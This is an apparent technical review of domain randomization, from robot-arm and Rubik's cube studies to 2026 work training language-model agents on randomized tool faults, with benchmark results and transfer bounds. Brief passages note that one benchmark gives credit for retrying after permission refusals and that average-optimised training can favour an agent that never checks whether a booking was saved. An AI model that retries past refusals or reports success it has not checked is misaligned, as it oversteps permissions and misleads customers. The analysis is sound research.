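# Where the domain randomization analogy breaks down for language-model agents

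## Domain randomization in robotics and faults in the tools of language-model agents

Domain randomization trains a machine-learning model in a simulator whose settings change at random, so that the learned behavior works across the whole range of settings. Roboticists adopted it in the 2010s because physical robots learn slowly and break, and simulators, where robots learn faster, never exactly match the real world. Since 2026, researchers have also applied it to language-model agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by sending requests to other software. Robots train under many values of friction, mass and lighting, while agents train with software that stalls, rejects their requests or returns bad data.

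### Policies, simulators and hidden quantities

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, acting in an environment and adjusting its behavior to collect more total numerical reward. The result is a policy, here a trained model, that maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) describes the environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor that weighs later rewards against earlier ones. Often the agent sees only part of the state, which makes the process partially observable. For example, a robot arm pushing a puck across a table can track the puck's position but has no sensor for the friction underneath it.

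A simulator is a program that computes what would happen next. Training a policy in one costs little and damages nothing, but the policy can come to depend on details that are true only in the simulator. The resulting loss, called the sim-to-real gap, is the difference between the best achievable performance in the real environment and the performance a policy trained in simulation achieves there.

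Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained an arm on the puck task. At the start of each episode (one complete attempt) their program drew a friction value for the puck from the interval 0.1 to 5 and kept it until the attempt ended. It drew on a logarithmic scale, which makes a value between 0.1 and 0.5 as likely as one between 1 and 5. The masses of the arm's links, the height of the table and other quantities varied too, 95 numbers in all. Training then searches for the policy π that maximizes

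$$J(\pi)=\int \rho(\mu)\,R(\pi,\mu)\,d\mu$$

Here μ is the list of random settings, ρ(μ) is the probability density the designer chose for them, and R(π, μ) is the total reward the policy collects in an average episode under those settings. The formula gives the average total reward over all the simulated worlds, weighted by how often each comes up. It includes nothing about the real table, so the designer has to hope that the table's friction lies inside the interval.

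On the real arm, a policy with memory of its earlier observations succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A policy without memory succeeded in 67% of 12, and one trained without any randomization failed all 10. The samples are small, but the differences are large. Peng and colleagues also tested which random quantities mattered by holding some fixed during training. Fixing the puck's friction cut the success rate on the real arm from 89% to 48%. Fixing the delay between actions cut it to 29%, and removing the sensor noise cut it to 25%. So randomizing the delay and the noise, which are easy to overlook in a pushing task, helped more than randomizing the friction.

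### Random textures and a Rubik's cube

The best-known visual example, from the same year, is Tobin, Fong and colleagues' *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a network to find an object on a table from a single camera image. They gave every surface in the simulated scene a random flat color, gradient or checker pattern, and varied the lights, the camera position and up to ten irrelevant objects, without trying to make the scene realistic. The idea was that with enough variety "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation".

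On 480 real webcam images, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot that used its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell markedly when training included fewer than 1,000 different textures. Leaving irrelevant objects out of the training images hurt more, raising the error on cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm even though every other kind of variation was still there. The network was an object detector trained on labeled images, with no reinforcement learning, and conventional planning software moved the arm.

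Someone still has to choose the ranges. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, a project of the AI company OpenAI, automated that choice. An ordinary solver program worked out the moves of the puzzle, and the policy's job was to carry them out with five robotic fingers. Their method, automatic domain randomization, starts from a single simulated environment whose values match measurements of the physical robot. It then repeats a short loop:

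1. Pick one parameter and set it to the lower or upper end of its current range, while all the others take random values from theirs.
2. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches.
3. Once enough results for that end of the range have come in, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the end outward by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inward.

The ranges therefore widen only as fast as the policy learns to handle values at their limits. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 meters per second squared, and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. Each parameter has its own range and varies independently of the others.

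After months of training, the best policy completed sequences of 15 face rotations in 60% of 10 trials and the hardest sequences, of 26 rotations, in 20%. It used sensors inside the cube to track the positions of the faces; with cameras alone, the success rates were 20% and zero. A policy trained with hand-set ranges never completed even the 15-rotation sequence, but it had only two weeks of training. A fairer comparison gave both methods equal training time on an easier task, turning a block to a given orientation. Training with automatic ranges led to an average of 13.3 successes in a row, compared with 2.7 for hand-set ranges. This comparison still somewhat favors the automatic ranges, because the hand-set ranges dated from an earlier version of the hardware and nobody had retuned them.

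Memory mattered here, as it did for the puck. Akkaya and colleagues conjectured that once there are too many simulated worlds to memorize, a network with memory learns to identify which one it is in. This works because friction and cube size stay the same throughout an episode, so the first few movements carry information about all the later ones. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took longest, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds, some 1.6 seconds faster than the first. When the researchers erased the network's memory partway through, the times jumped and then fell again. A second, small network used the contents of that memory to predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy, though it did little better than chance on the cube's mass.

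In their November 2026 survey, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu discuss domain randomization alongside two other responses to the sim-to-real gap: correcting the simulator with real measurements, and inferring the robot's dynamics during use. They report that designers still set the randomization ranges largely by experience, and that robust policies risk being conservative, since a policy that must handle every condition may not do especially well in any of them. Randomization alone is sometimes not enough. For one four-legged robot in 2018, engineers first had to build a better model of the motors, and then randomized only the remaining uncertainty.

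### One tool call and the ways it can go wrong

A tool call is a structured request from a language model to a piece of software, with a tool name and arguments. For example, if a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday, the agent might call "change_flight" with a reservation number, the new flight and a payment method. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on requests of this kind. The agent can read and change the reservations database only through tools. The tools are deterministic, so the same call on the same database always has the same effect.

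Live software is less orderly. *Order Changes*, part of the documentation for the commercial flight-booking service Duffel, describes changing a booking in two calls. The first creates a pending change and returns the amount due. The second confirms the change, updates the booking with the airline and charges the customer. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats tool use as a partially observable process whose hidden state includes the user's real intent, the inner workings of each tool and the current health of every service. The agent has to infer this state from replies, which may be data, messages or errors (*τ²-Bench*; Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025).

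A fault is any departure of a tool from what its description promises the agent, in this case a changed booking. It counts as a fault whether or not an error appears, and it is explicit when one does. The simplest explicit fault is a timeout, where no answer arrives within the allowed time and the agent cannot tell whether the change went through. According to Duffel's *We’ve added a new error code*, a request to an airline that times out can leave an order on the airline's system that Duffel has no record of. An agent that tries again may buy a second ticket.

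A rate limit is less dangerous. The service rejects the call, usually with the status code 429, because too many requests have arrived in a short period, and waiting solves the problem. Faults like this, which disappear on a later attempt, are called transient. A changed data format is usually persistent. If the service has renamed "departure_date" to "date", the old call will keep failing until the agent rewrites it.

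In a silent fault, a tool returns a plausible but wrong or incomplete result with no error. A search for Thursday flights may return ten of forty flights with no sign that any are missing, and the agent then tells the customer that nothing leaves after noon. The tool may also return a wrong value, such as a departure time stored before the airline changed its schedule. Duffel's *When you fetch an order, we'll now check with the airline* announces a remedy for such outdated values, a fresh check with the airline "where possible".

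The worst fault for the customer is a reported success when nothing was saved. Duffel uses the status code 202 for a request that it has accepted but not finished processing. Duffel's *We have added a test case for order.creation_failed webhook* describes a card payment that returns 202 and then triggers a separate notice that the order has failed. If a tool turns the 202 into "your booking is complete", the model receives false information, and the correction may never reach the conversation.

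Whether a fault is explicit can depend on the software between the tool and the model. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, reports tool errors and protocol errors through separate channels. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the model reads a tool error as part of the result and can recover from it, but a protocol error never reaches the model. A developer who injects faults, deliberately making a tool misbehave during training or testing, therefore has to decide where in this chain to do it. A fault family is a set of faults with the same mechanism, such as all timeouts or all changes of data format.

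Suppose the customer holds a basic-economy ticket, which the airline's rules in Yao and colleagues' test do not allow anyone to change, and the booking system answers "permission denied". This is a refusal, not a fault, because the system is correctly denying an action. Duffel returns the code 403 when the caller's credentials are valid but its permissions are insufficient. To a language model, 403 looks much like 429 or 500, since all are short error messages. But while the agent should try again after a rate limit, after a refusal it should stop and explain, or offer something the rules permit. In Yao and colleagues' example, the permitted alternative is to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

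Temporary faults and refusals are easy to mix up in training data. Zhou and colleagues count 401 and 403, the codes for missing credentials and missing permission, as transient errors, and give full credit to a model that retries. Retrying can be right when a login has expired, but it is the wrong habit to reward when a tool refuses a request because the ticket is basic economy. Robotics offers only partial guidance, since Nick Jakobi's 1997 theory concerns simulator features that a controller should learn to ignore, whereas an agent should obey a refusal.

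### The analogy as its advocates state it

Liu, Chen and colleagues make the fullest case for applying domain randomization to language-model agents in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, a research agenda from June 2026. They argue that agent developers are "reinventing the wheel" by treating unreliable deployment as a new phenomenon, when robotics has studied the same problem for years. Following Da and colleagues' scheme, they sort the differences between simulation and reality by the parts of a Markov decision process and find a counterpart for each in agents.

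| Gap | In robotics | In language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy, partial or differently encoded sensor readings | Typos, paraphrases, other languages, errors in speech or text recognition |
| Action | Simplified controls, imprecise execution, delay | Tools with identical names or overlapping functions |
| Transition | Wrong values for the dynamics, such as friction | Timeouts, partial failures, incomplete data |
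| Reward | A simulated reward that misses part of the real goal | Ignored cost and waiting time, hidden fees, misleading tool names |

They conclude from the mapping that developers should vary all four during training, raise the severity step by step (with more frequent timeouts, for example), and reward recovery after a failed call. Most of the faults in the flight example fall in the transition row, but a stale departure time fits better under observation because the booking itself is intact.

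The agenda's main numerical evidence concerns observation. It cites a study of multilingual tool calling in which the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the instructions changed from English to Chinese, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models generally interpreted the request correctly and picked the right tool, but filled in values in Chinese where the software expected English. These results are good evidence of a gap, but they don't show that randomization closes it. The agenda contains no training experiment, although Zhou and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the agenda, had trained a small model with randomization a month earlier.

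Liu and colleagues also define the gap differently, as a policy's score in simulation minus the same policy's score in reality. An agent that completes half its tasks in both places has no gap by their measure. If the best possible agent would complete 90% of the real tasks, the gap measured against that agent is 40 percentage points. Under their definition, training that only lowers the simulated score also counts as progress.

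The analogy's reach depends on three questions. The first is whether a designer can sample faults broadly enough. Friction can be measured on a single scale, so a designer can set a sensible minimum and maximum and sample anywhere between them. Tool faults such as timeouts and renamed fields share no such scale, and the list of possible faults has no obvious end. Faults also occur together, as when an overloaded service both slows down and truncates its answers. Liu and colleagues count tests that reflect such correlations and are still practical to run among the most important open problems.

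Another difference is whether the faults depend on the task. The table under the puck has the same friction wherever the target is. A truncated list of flights, however, harms only the customer whose flight is missing from it, and retrying after a timeout is harmless for a search but can duplicate a purchase.

Finally, the two cases differ in what a developer may claim afterwards. Peng and colleagues could state the range of friction to which their policy had been exposed. For an agent, the corresponding statement is a coverage claim, which specifies the faults, combinations or share of real use that a training or test set represents. A claim about real use also requires the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the tasks and faults that the agent encounters in use. A list of injected faults, however long, does not supply those probabilities.

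## What training on randomized tool faults has achieved

Small language models trained on randomized disturbances handle faulty tools better, and part of the improvement extends to faults that were not in the training. The evidence comes from four training studies published in 2026. The studies randomize very different things, from a few irrelevant sentences to tool results that a second model corrupts mid-task.

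### How much disturbances cost an ordinary agent

Zhou and colleagues built the AgentRobustBench benchmark from 199 tasks in five older tests of tool use. In each task, the model reads a request and a short list of tools, and must call the right tool with the right arguments. They then altered the tasks in 22 ways, called perturbations, to produce 3,522 new versions.

- Four perturbations change the wording of the request or of the tool descriptions.
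- Six add confusing tools, such as a second tool with the same name.
- Six change what tools advertise about their cost and speed. The team classes these as reward-related, since a deployed agent may also have to save money and time.
- Six are runtime errors, which belong to the transition row of the mapping from robotics. The test program intercepts the model's first call, returns a fixed error message and scores what the model does next.

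The team matched each of the 22 perturbations to a bug report from real agent software or to a published study, though four of the matches are loose.

They tested 20 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), along with OpenAI's o4-mini. Changed wording lowered each model's accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on average, although typos alone lowered one model's by 13. Confusing tools mostly lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, runtime errors by about 30, and misleading cost or speed information by about 40. Larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, runtime errors lowered accuracy by 29 points at 8 billion parameters, 25 at 14 billion and 38 at 32 billion.

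The figure of 40 points probably overstates the problem. In two of the six reward-related perturbations, the test adds a tool with an abbreviated name and makes it the only correct answer. One model, when asked for the capital of Brazil, called "country_info.capital" and scored zero because the answer key required "cou_info.cap". Zhou and colleagues attribute such choices to a bias toward familiar names, but the call would have served a user who only wanted to know the capital. o4-mini lost about 60 points on each of these two perturbations and between 10 and 16 on each of the other four.

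The tasks are also very short. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, including larger commercial ones, on longer tasks such as customer service, food delivery and answering questions by search. They drew their list of disturbances from logs of real conversations between users and agents, and had a language model rewrite user messages or tool results while the agent worked. They tuned the rewriting model's instructions to disrupt a strong agent (OpenAI's o3) as much as possible while keeping every task solvable, then used the same instructions for all the models.

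Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. On the customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 81% of the time without noise, 72% with noisy users and 61% with noisy tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with step-by-step reasoning succeeded 73%, 65% and 57% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Tool failures did more damage than any other tool noise, and noise in the middle of a task hurt most models more than noise at the start or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that by the middle, an agent relies more confidently on the information it has gathered and so accepts bad data as correct. They designed the noise to be harmful, so the drops don't estimate how much accuracy an agent loses in ordinary use.

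### Training on altered prompts and testing on runtime errors

Zhou and colleagues propose ToolRL-DR, a small change to an existing training recipe called ToolRL. Both start from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and use a reinforcement-learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers each prompt four times. A program scores each answer for its format, the tool's name and the arguments, and training makes the answers that scored above the average of the four more likely.

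The training set replaces ToolRL's 4,000 clean examples with 3,984 perturbed ones, spread evenly over 16 of the 22 perturbations. Of the perturbed examples, 79 were set aside for choosing the final version of the model. Training took about nine hours on two workstation graphics cards.

The training data leaves out the six runtime errors because the examples are fixed texts and no tool ever runs, so nothing can time out. This is a more limited form of domain randomization than the original in robotics. The simulator of Peng and colleagues responded to every push of the puck with altered physics, whereas here the model reads an altered prompt and makes one call. The omission does have an advantage, because any improvement on runtime errors has to come from training on something else.

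The gap between accuracy on clean tasks and accuracy after a runtime error was 31.5 points for the public ToolRL model and 23.1 for the randomized one, a reduction of 8.4 points, or about 27%. Accuracy on clean tasks stayed level (63.8% and 64.3%), and accuracy over all perturbed tasks rose from 40.4% to 46.3%. The gap for confusing tools did not shrink, even though the training data included such tools. A second version, trained on about half clean and half perturbed examples, had nearly the same runtime gap of 23.2 points.

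The failures suggest that the model improved by becoming more persistent after errors. In 1,194 trials with a runtime error, the ToolRL model failed 808 times. In 47.0% of these failures it made no second call. For example, after a timeout on a bank-balance query, it asked the user to provide the access token again. In the other 53.0% it made a wrong call. The randomized model failed 702 times, omitting the call in 34.2% of failures and making a wrong one in 65.8%. Omitted calls therefore fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, so the added persistence mostly helped. The extra wrong calls do no harm in a test that never executes them, but they might in a live booking system.

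Zhou and colleagues compare the randomized model mainly with ToolRL. The comparison looks different when we include the model both started from. The table gives accuracy in percent after each error.

| Error after the first call | Original 3B model | Clean training (ToolRL) | Randomized training | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3 | 47.7 | 54.8 | 62.3 |
| Rate limit | 19.1 | 7.0 | 19.1 | 7.0 |
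| Missing or expired credentials | 19.6 | 10.6 | 21.6 | 9.5 |
| Server error | 39.7 | 33.7 | 47.2 | 61.3 |
| Unreadable response | 54.3 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 66.8 |
| Changed data format | 35.7 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 52.3 |

Clean training made the model worse at recovering from timeouts, rate limits, credential errors and server errors. After randomized training, it handled the first two about as well as the original model and the others somewhat better. The runtime gap was 23.7 points for the original model and 23.1 after randomized training, so much of the 27% comes from avoiding the damage done by clean training. Randomized training also raised average accuracy across the six errors from the original model's 37.1% to 41.2%, but accuracy on clean tasks rose by nearly as much.

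Imitation hurt accuracy after runtime errors far more than reinforcement learning on clean examples did. A model of the same size that learned by copying correct calls from the clean examples was about 2% accurate after a runtime error.

The table also shows that the error appears only once and that a model gets full credit for then making the correct call, even if it only repeats its previous call. The same is true of the changed data format. The injected message reports an unexpected structure in the tool's response, so the model never has to adapt to a renamed field. For credential errors, part of the measured gain could come from retrying when the agent should stop.

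In a harder test, the timeout repeated on up to three calls in a row, and the ToolRL model's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. The team ran this test only on the model with clean training, so it doesn't show whether the persistence that randomized training adds would last through repeated failures. They also combined a typo with a misleading tool. Accuracy was 6.9% with or without the typo, but it was already too low to fall much further.

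### Transfer to a family that training left out

Zhou and colleagues measured transfer more directly in a separate experiment. They trained two more models on equal numbers of examples, one with only changed wording and confusing tools, and the other with reward-related perturbations as well. On the reward-related tasks, accuracy was 18.8% for ToolRL, 23.0% for the first new model and 30.3% for the second.

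The gain from unrelated perturbations is therefore 4.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.8. Including the tested fault family in training added another 7.3 points. Transfer from other faults thus accounts for a little over a third of the total improvement, but a developer who knows that a fault family matters would do much better to include it.

The same experiment shows why the gap is a poor measure by itself. The first new model's gap on reward-related tasks shrank by 6.2 points, but its accuracy on them rose by only 4.2. The other 2 points came from lower accuracy on clean tasks.

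The confidence intervals on these differences account only for which tasks happened to be in the test. They don't cover variation between training runs, because each training recipe ran once. They are probably also somewhat too narrow. For accuracy over all perturbed tasks, the paper gives a margin of 1.6 points, which is what one would expect from about 3,500 independent tasks, but these are variants of only 199. Still, the randomized model beat the ToolRL model on all six runtime errors, and the half-clean version, from a separate training run, did about equally well. It is safe to conclude that these two models recover from a single announced error more often than the ToolRL model does, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

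Single-turn tasks leave out much of what can go wrong over many calls. When an agent books a trip, for example, an error in its second call can spoil the ninth. The six runtime errors also include no silent faults, such as outdated results or tools that report success without doing anything. Zhou and colleagues list both as work for a future version.

### Letting tools misbehave during training

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, went further and corrupted tool results while the agent was working. Their method, NoisyAgent, trains on multi-step tasks in artificial environments, each with working tools, a database and a simulated user. A language model generates the noise. Before a task starts, it can make the simulated user vague, inconsistent or long-winded without changing the task's goal. During the task, it replaces some tool results with errors, truncated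 data, misleading information or unnecessary detail, so the training includes silent faults.

The agent attempts each task 64 times, and at most half of the attempts are noisy. As in ordinary GRPO, training depends on how an attempt compares with others at the same task:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here r is the reward of attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes the agent's actions in that attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Chen and colleagues compute μ and σ separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and 60% of the clean attempts and 20% of the noisy ones succeed. In a single pooled group, every success would have an A of about 1.2. With separate groups, a clean success gets about 0.8 and a noisy success gets 2.0. The agent therefore learns more from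 a success under noise than from a clean one, and is penalized less for a failure under noise.

Training begins without noise. For each type of noise, the program compares success rates on clean and noisy attempts at the same tasks. Once the difference is below 5 percentage points, the program raises both the share of noisy attempts and their difficulty, for example by making tool faults more frequent.

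This resembles the automatic ranges that Akkaya and colleagues used for the robot hand, which widened only when the policy did well at their limits. The noise rule is weaker, because the difference between clean and noisy attempts is also small when the agent fails equally often at both. The rule would then add noise for an agent that can't yet do the task.

Chen and colleagues trained models of 8 and 32 billion parameters with noise and compared them with models trained using the same reinforcement-learning algorithm without noise. On AgentNoiseBench, the noise-trained models did better in all six domains. Averaged over the domains, the success rate rose by 3.8 percentage points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. The largest gain was on airline tasks, where the larger model's success rate rose from 39.0% to 46.0%.

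The noise-trained models also scored 0.5 to 3 points higher in each domain on the ordinary versions of these tests. A real gain would be encouraging, because robust policies in robotics risk doing somewhat worse under normal conditions. But the margins are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. Although all twelve comparisons favor noise training, they involve only two noise-trained models, so they are weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be.

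To find out which parts of the method mattered, the team removed them one at a time. These are the smaller model's success rates in percent on food-delivery tasks:

| Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Clean attempts only | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Clean and noisy attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
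| Clean and noisy attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Training with noise in every attempt worked worse than training with no noise, even when the test was noisy. Mixing clean and noisy attempts accounts for most of the benefit, and gradually increasing the noise adds only 1.5 points. In robotics, by contrast, Peng and colleagues randomized every episode. ToolRL-DR also trained without clean examples, with no loss in performance. A likely explanation is that an altered prompt still has one clear answer, whereas in a long task with many corrupted results, the agent may succeed too rarely to learn much.

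The gains on AgentNoiseBench are not evidence of transfer to unseen fault families, because all seven noise types used in training have a counterpart in the test and several people worked on both projects. But the tasks and the noise generator's instructions differed between training and test, so the agents learned more than the quirks of one simulator.

### Persistence in one study and adaptation in another

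The studies differ on how robust agents behave. Randomized training led to more calls after an error in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, but fewer in Chen and colleagues'. On noisy retail tasks, Chen and colleagues' smaller model made 11.4 tool calls per task after noise training, compared with 13.7 after clean training, and wrote about twice as much text to the user. Chen and colleagues interpret this as less redundant tool use and clearer communication.

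Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) even penalize repetition. In their OpenAgent study, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on map lookups and calculations in a sandbox. One version learned by imitating worked examples and another by reinforcement learning, and both became nearly perfect as long as nothing changed.

The team then replaced the tool names in the sandbox with random identifiers and changed a tool that had multiplied by 0.5 to multiply by 0.1. Some tools returned a plain-text log instead of structured data, and others returned an error or silently returned nothing. None of these variations had appeared in training.

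One measure used in the OpenAgent sandbox is exp(−(n − 1)), where n is the number of times the agent repeats an invalid call. An agent that changes course after the first failure scores 1. After two invalid calls the score is 0.37, and after three it is 0.14. On AgentRobustBench, repeating the same correct call earns full marks. Each rule suits its own test, because in the OpenAgent sandbox the broken tool stays broken and another can do its job, while on AgentRobustBench the fault has passed by the second attempt. But an agent that has learned to do well on one of these tests could easily do badly on the other, and a developer can't tell from the word "robustness" in a paper's title which behavior the agent learned.

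Both versions of the agent performed worse in the changed sandbox. The version trained by imitation kept using memorized tool names and sequences of steps. The version trained with reinforcement learning better understood what the tools did but had trouble recognizing when a task had become impossible. Lv and colleagues link this to its rewards, which push it to complete tasks.

Their remedy, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, adds abnormal tool results and altered names to the worked examples, and they report that it reduces the loss of performance. This is domain randomization for imitation learning. It gives the designer more control than a numerical reward does, because each example can also demonstrate the right response to the fault. It does not solve the other version's problem with impossible tasks.

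### What clean training takes away

The mildest form of randomization involves no faults. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant text to the observations of an 8-billion-parameter agent during training. For example, an agent in a simulated household might read that a monitor is showing a shopping page. The goal, possible actions and rewards stayed the same. This resembles how Tobin and colleagues added irrelevant objects to their camera images.

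The researchers trained the agent in one environment at a time and tested it in others. The environments were a simulated household, an online shop, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They added text to about half of the training attempts, and repeated every experiment with three random seeds. Too little text had no noticeable effect, and too much made the training task hard to learn.

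Their results resemble the table of runtime errors above. Before reinforcement learning, the version of the agent first trained on worked examples succeeded on an average of 18.0% of tasks in the three environments other than the shop. After reinforcement learning in the shop, that average fell to 13.3%. With irrelevant text added during that training, it was 17.7%, a relative improvement of 33.4% over training without the text. The relative improvements were smaller for agents trained in the household or on Sokoban, at 7.0% and 5.7%. In all three cases, the average with added text was still below its level before reinforcement learning.

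In both studies, training in a clean environment eroded abilities the model already had, and randomization limited the loss. Roboticists rarely face this problem in the same form, because a policy such as the one for pushing pucks starts with no abilities to lose. The loss also affects how to interpret a reported gain. A comparison with a model trained in the clean environment shows whether randomization is worth adding to a training run that will happen anyway. To find out whether the agent has learned something new about faults, one has to compare it with the model before training.

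All this evidence is weaker than the evidence from robotics in one respect. Peng and colleagues moved their policy to a physical arm and counted its successes there. The four training studies measured success only in simulators or on fixed sets of test tasks, so they did not test transfer to real use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real noise can be more complex than theirs and can change over time. Good results under a second simulator's faults are encouraging, but how much they show about real use depends on how closely those faults resemble real ones.

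The trained models are also small, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The studies show that faults hurt the commercial models above, o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but none of the studies trained those models on randomized faults. A larger model may gain less from such training if it already recovers well, or more if its training has been longer and cleaner. The AgentRobustBench results give some indication of how much the starting model matters. Qwen3-14B, which had no training on perturbed examples in this study, got 52.9% of the perturbed tasks right, 6.6 points more than the 3-billion-parameter model trained with randomization. That lead is slightly larger than the 5.9 points that the smaller model had gained over ToolRL.

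## Checking the conditions under which domain randomization is proved to work

A mathematical proof could partly make up for the lack of tests in real use by showing in advance when training on random simulators carries over to an environment the policy was not trained on. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved the main results of this kind in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*. They are a different team from the one behind NoisyAgent. They had robots in mind, so anyone applying the results to software has to check whether the conditions still hold.

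### The model and its bounds

Chen and colleagues treat the simulator as a set of M environments that have the same states, actions and rewards, and differ only in how likely each next state is after an action. At the start of an episode, the program picks one environment at random, each with probability 1/M, and keeps it for all H steps. The agent sees the current state at every step but not which environment it is in. For the flight-booking agent, one environment might contain a booking service that works, another a service that often times out, and a third a search tool that cuts its results short.

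Let V<sub>i</sub>(π) be the total reward that policy π collects on average in environment i, and V<sub>i</sub>* the most that any policy could collect there. Each step pays between 0 and 1, so no total exceeds H. Chen and colleagues assume that training succeeds completely and finds the policy with the highest average value:

$$\pi_{DR}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}V_i(\pi)$$

They also assume that one of the M environments is the real one, though the designer doesn't know which. If it is environment r, the sim-to-real gap, measured as before from the best achievable performance, is

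$$\mathrm{Gap}=V_r^*-V_r(\pi_{DR})$$

The size of the gap depends on how easily the agent can move around. Let D be a number of steps such that, from any state, a suitable policy reaches any other state within D steps on average. Suppose also that the agent can tell the environments apart. For every pair, there is some action in some state after which the probabilities of the next states differ by at least δ in total. Then

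$$\mathrm{Gap}=O\!\left(\frac{D\,M^3\,\log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right)$$

where S is the number of states and O(·) means "at most this, up to a constant factor". The length of the episode, H, appears only inside logarithms. The agent makes most of its mistakes early, while it works out where it is, and few after that. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, later tightened the logarithms but not the factor M³.

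If some environments are too similar to tell apart, the bound is weaker:

$$\mathrm{Gap}=O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right)$$

The total loss can now grow with the square root of H, so the loss per step still shrinks as episodes get longer. Chen and colleagues also prove that this growth is unavoidable, because for any policy there is a set of M environments in which the policy loses at least on the order of √(DMH).

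An interval of friction values contains infinitely many environments, and the chance of drawing exactly the real one is zero. What counts then is the probability ν(ε) of drawing an environment within some distance ε of the real one. The bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Gap}=O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e\,H\log(H\cdot N)}}{\nu(\varepsilon)}+L\varepsilon\right)$$

L is the rate at which a policy's value changes with distance between environments. N is roughly the number of sample environments needed to represent the whole set to a precision of 1/H. The eluder dimension d<sub>e</sub> is roughly the number of observations the agent can fail to predict before it can predict the rest.

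These formulas describe how the gap grows, but they rarely give a usable figure. With D = 5, M = 20 and a constant factor of 1, the second bound falls below H, the largest possible loss, only when an episode lasts longer than about 3.6 million steps. The agents in the NoisyAgent study made between 11 and 14 tool calls on retail tasks, and a walking robot that makes 40 decisions a second would take about 25 hours to reach that length. Neither field can get a performance guarantee from the theorem, but one step of the proof is simple enough to use directly.

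### Why a good average can hide a failure

Suppose someone can describe a single policy, π̂, that loses at most C in every one of the M environments. Write ℓ<sub>i</sub>(π) = V<sub>i</sub>* − V<sub>i</sub>(π) for the loss of a policy in environment i. Since π<sub>DR</sub> has the highest average value, it also has the lowest average loss:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \ell_i(\pi_{DR})\ \le\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \ell_i(\hat\pi)\ \le\ C$$

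Multiplying by M shows that the losses of π<sub>DR</sub> add up to at most MC. Since no loss is negative, each one is at most MC, including the loss in the real environment.

The rest of the proof constructs a π̂ with a small C. When the environments are distinguishable, π̂ uses elimination. It picks two candidate environments, goes to the state where their predictions for some action differ most, and tries that action many times. It then discards the less likely candidate and repeats until one is left. When some environments are too similar for this, π̂ acts as if it were in the most favorable candidate until what it observes differs too much from that candidate's predictions. An agent could safely use elimination on a search tool, but it can't buy the same ticket thirty times to learn how the payment service behaves.

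If a perfect episode earns 100 points and C is 2, the lemma implies that the average-optimal policy for 20 training variants loses at most 40 points in any one of them. The bound becomes uninformative at 50 variants, where it reaches 100 points, the most a policy can lose. With 200 variants, it is 400 points.

Across 200 variants, each scored out of 100, a policy that is perfect in 199 and fails completely in the last loses half a point on average. A policy that loses 2 points in every variant has four times the average loss, so training for the average will select the first policy. Suppose the last variant is a booking tool that reports success without saving anything, and that checking every booking lowers the score by 2 points. An agent that never checks then has the best average. Adding new kinds of faults to a training set can therefore weaken the guarantee for each fault already in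 it.

The designer can counter this by changing the sampling probabilities. If training draws a variant with probability p instead of 1/M, the same argument shows that the loss on that variant is at most C/p. Drawing the false success message in a fifth of all episodes lowers its bound to 10 points, but raises the bounds on the other variants because they are drawn less often.

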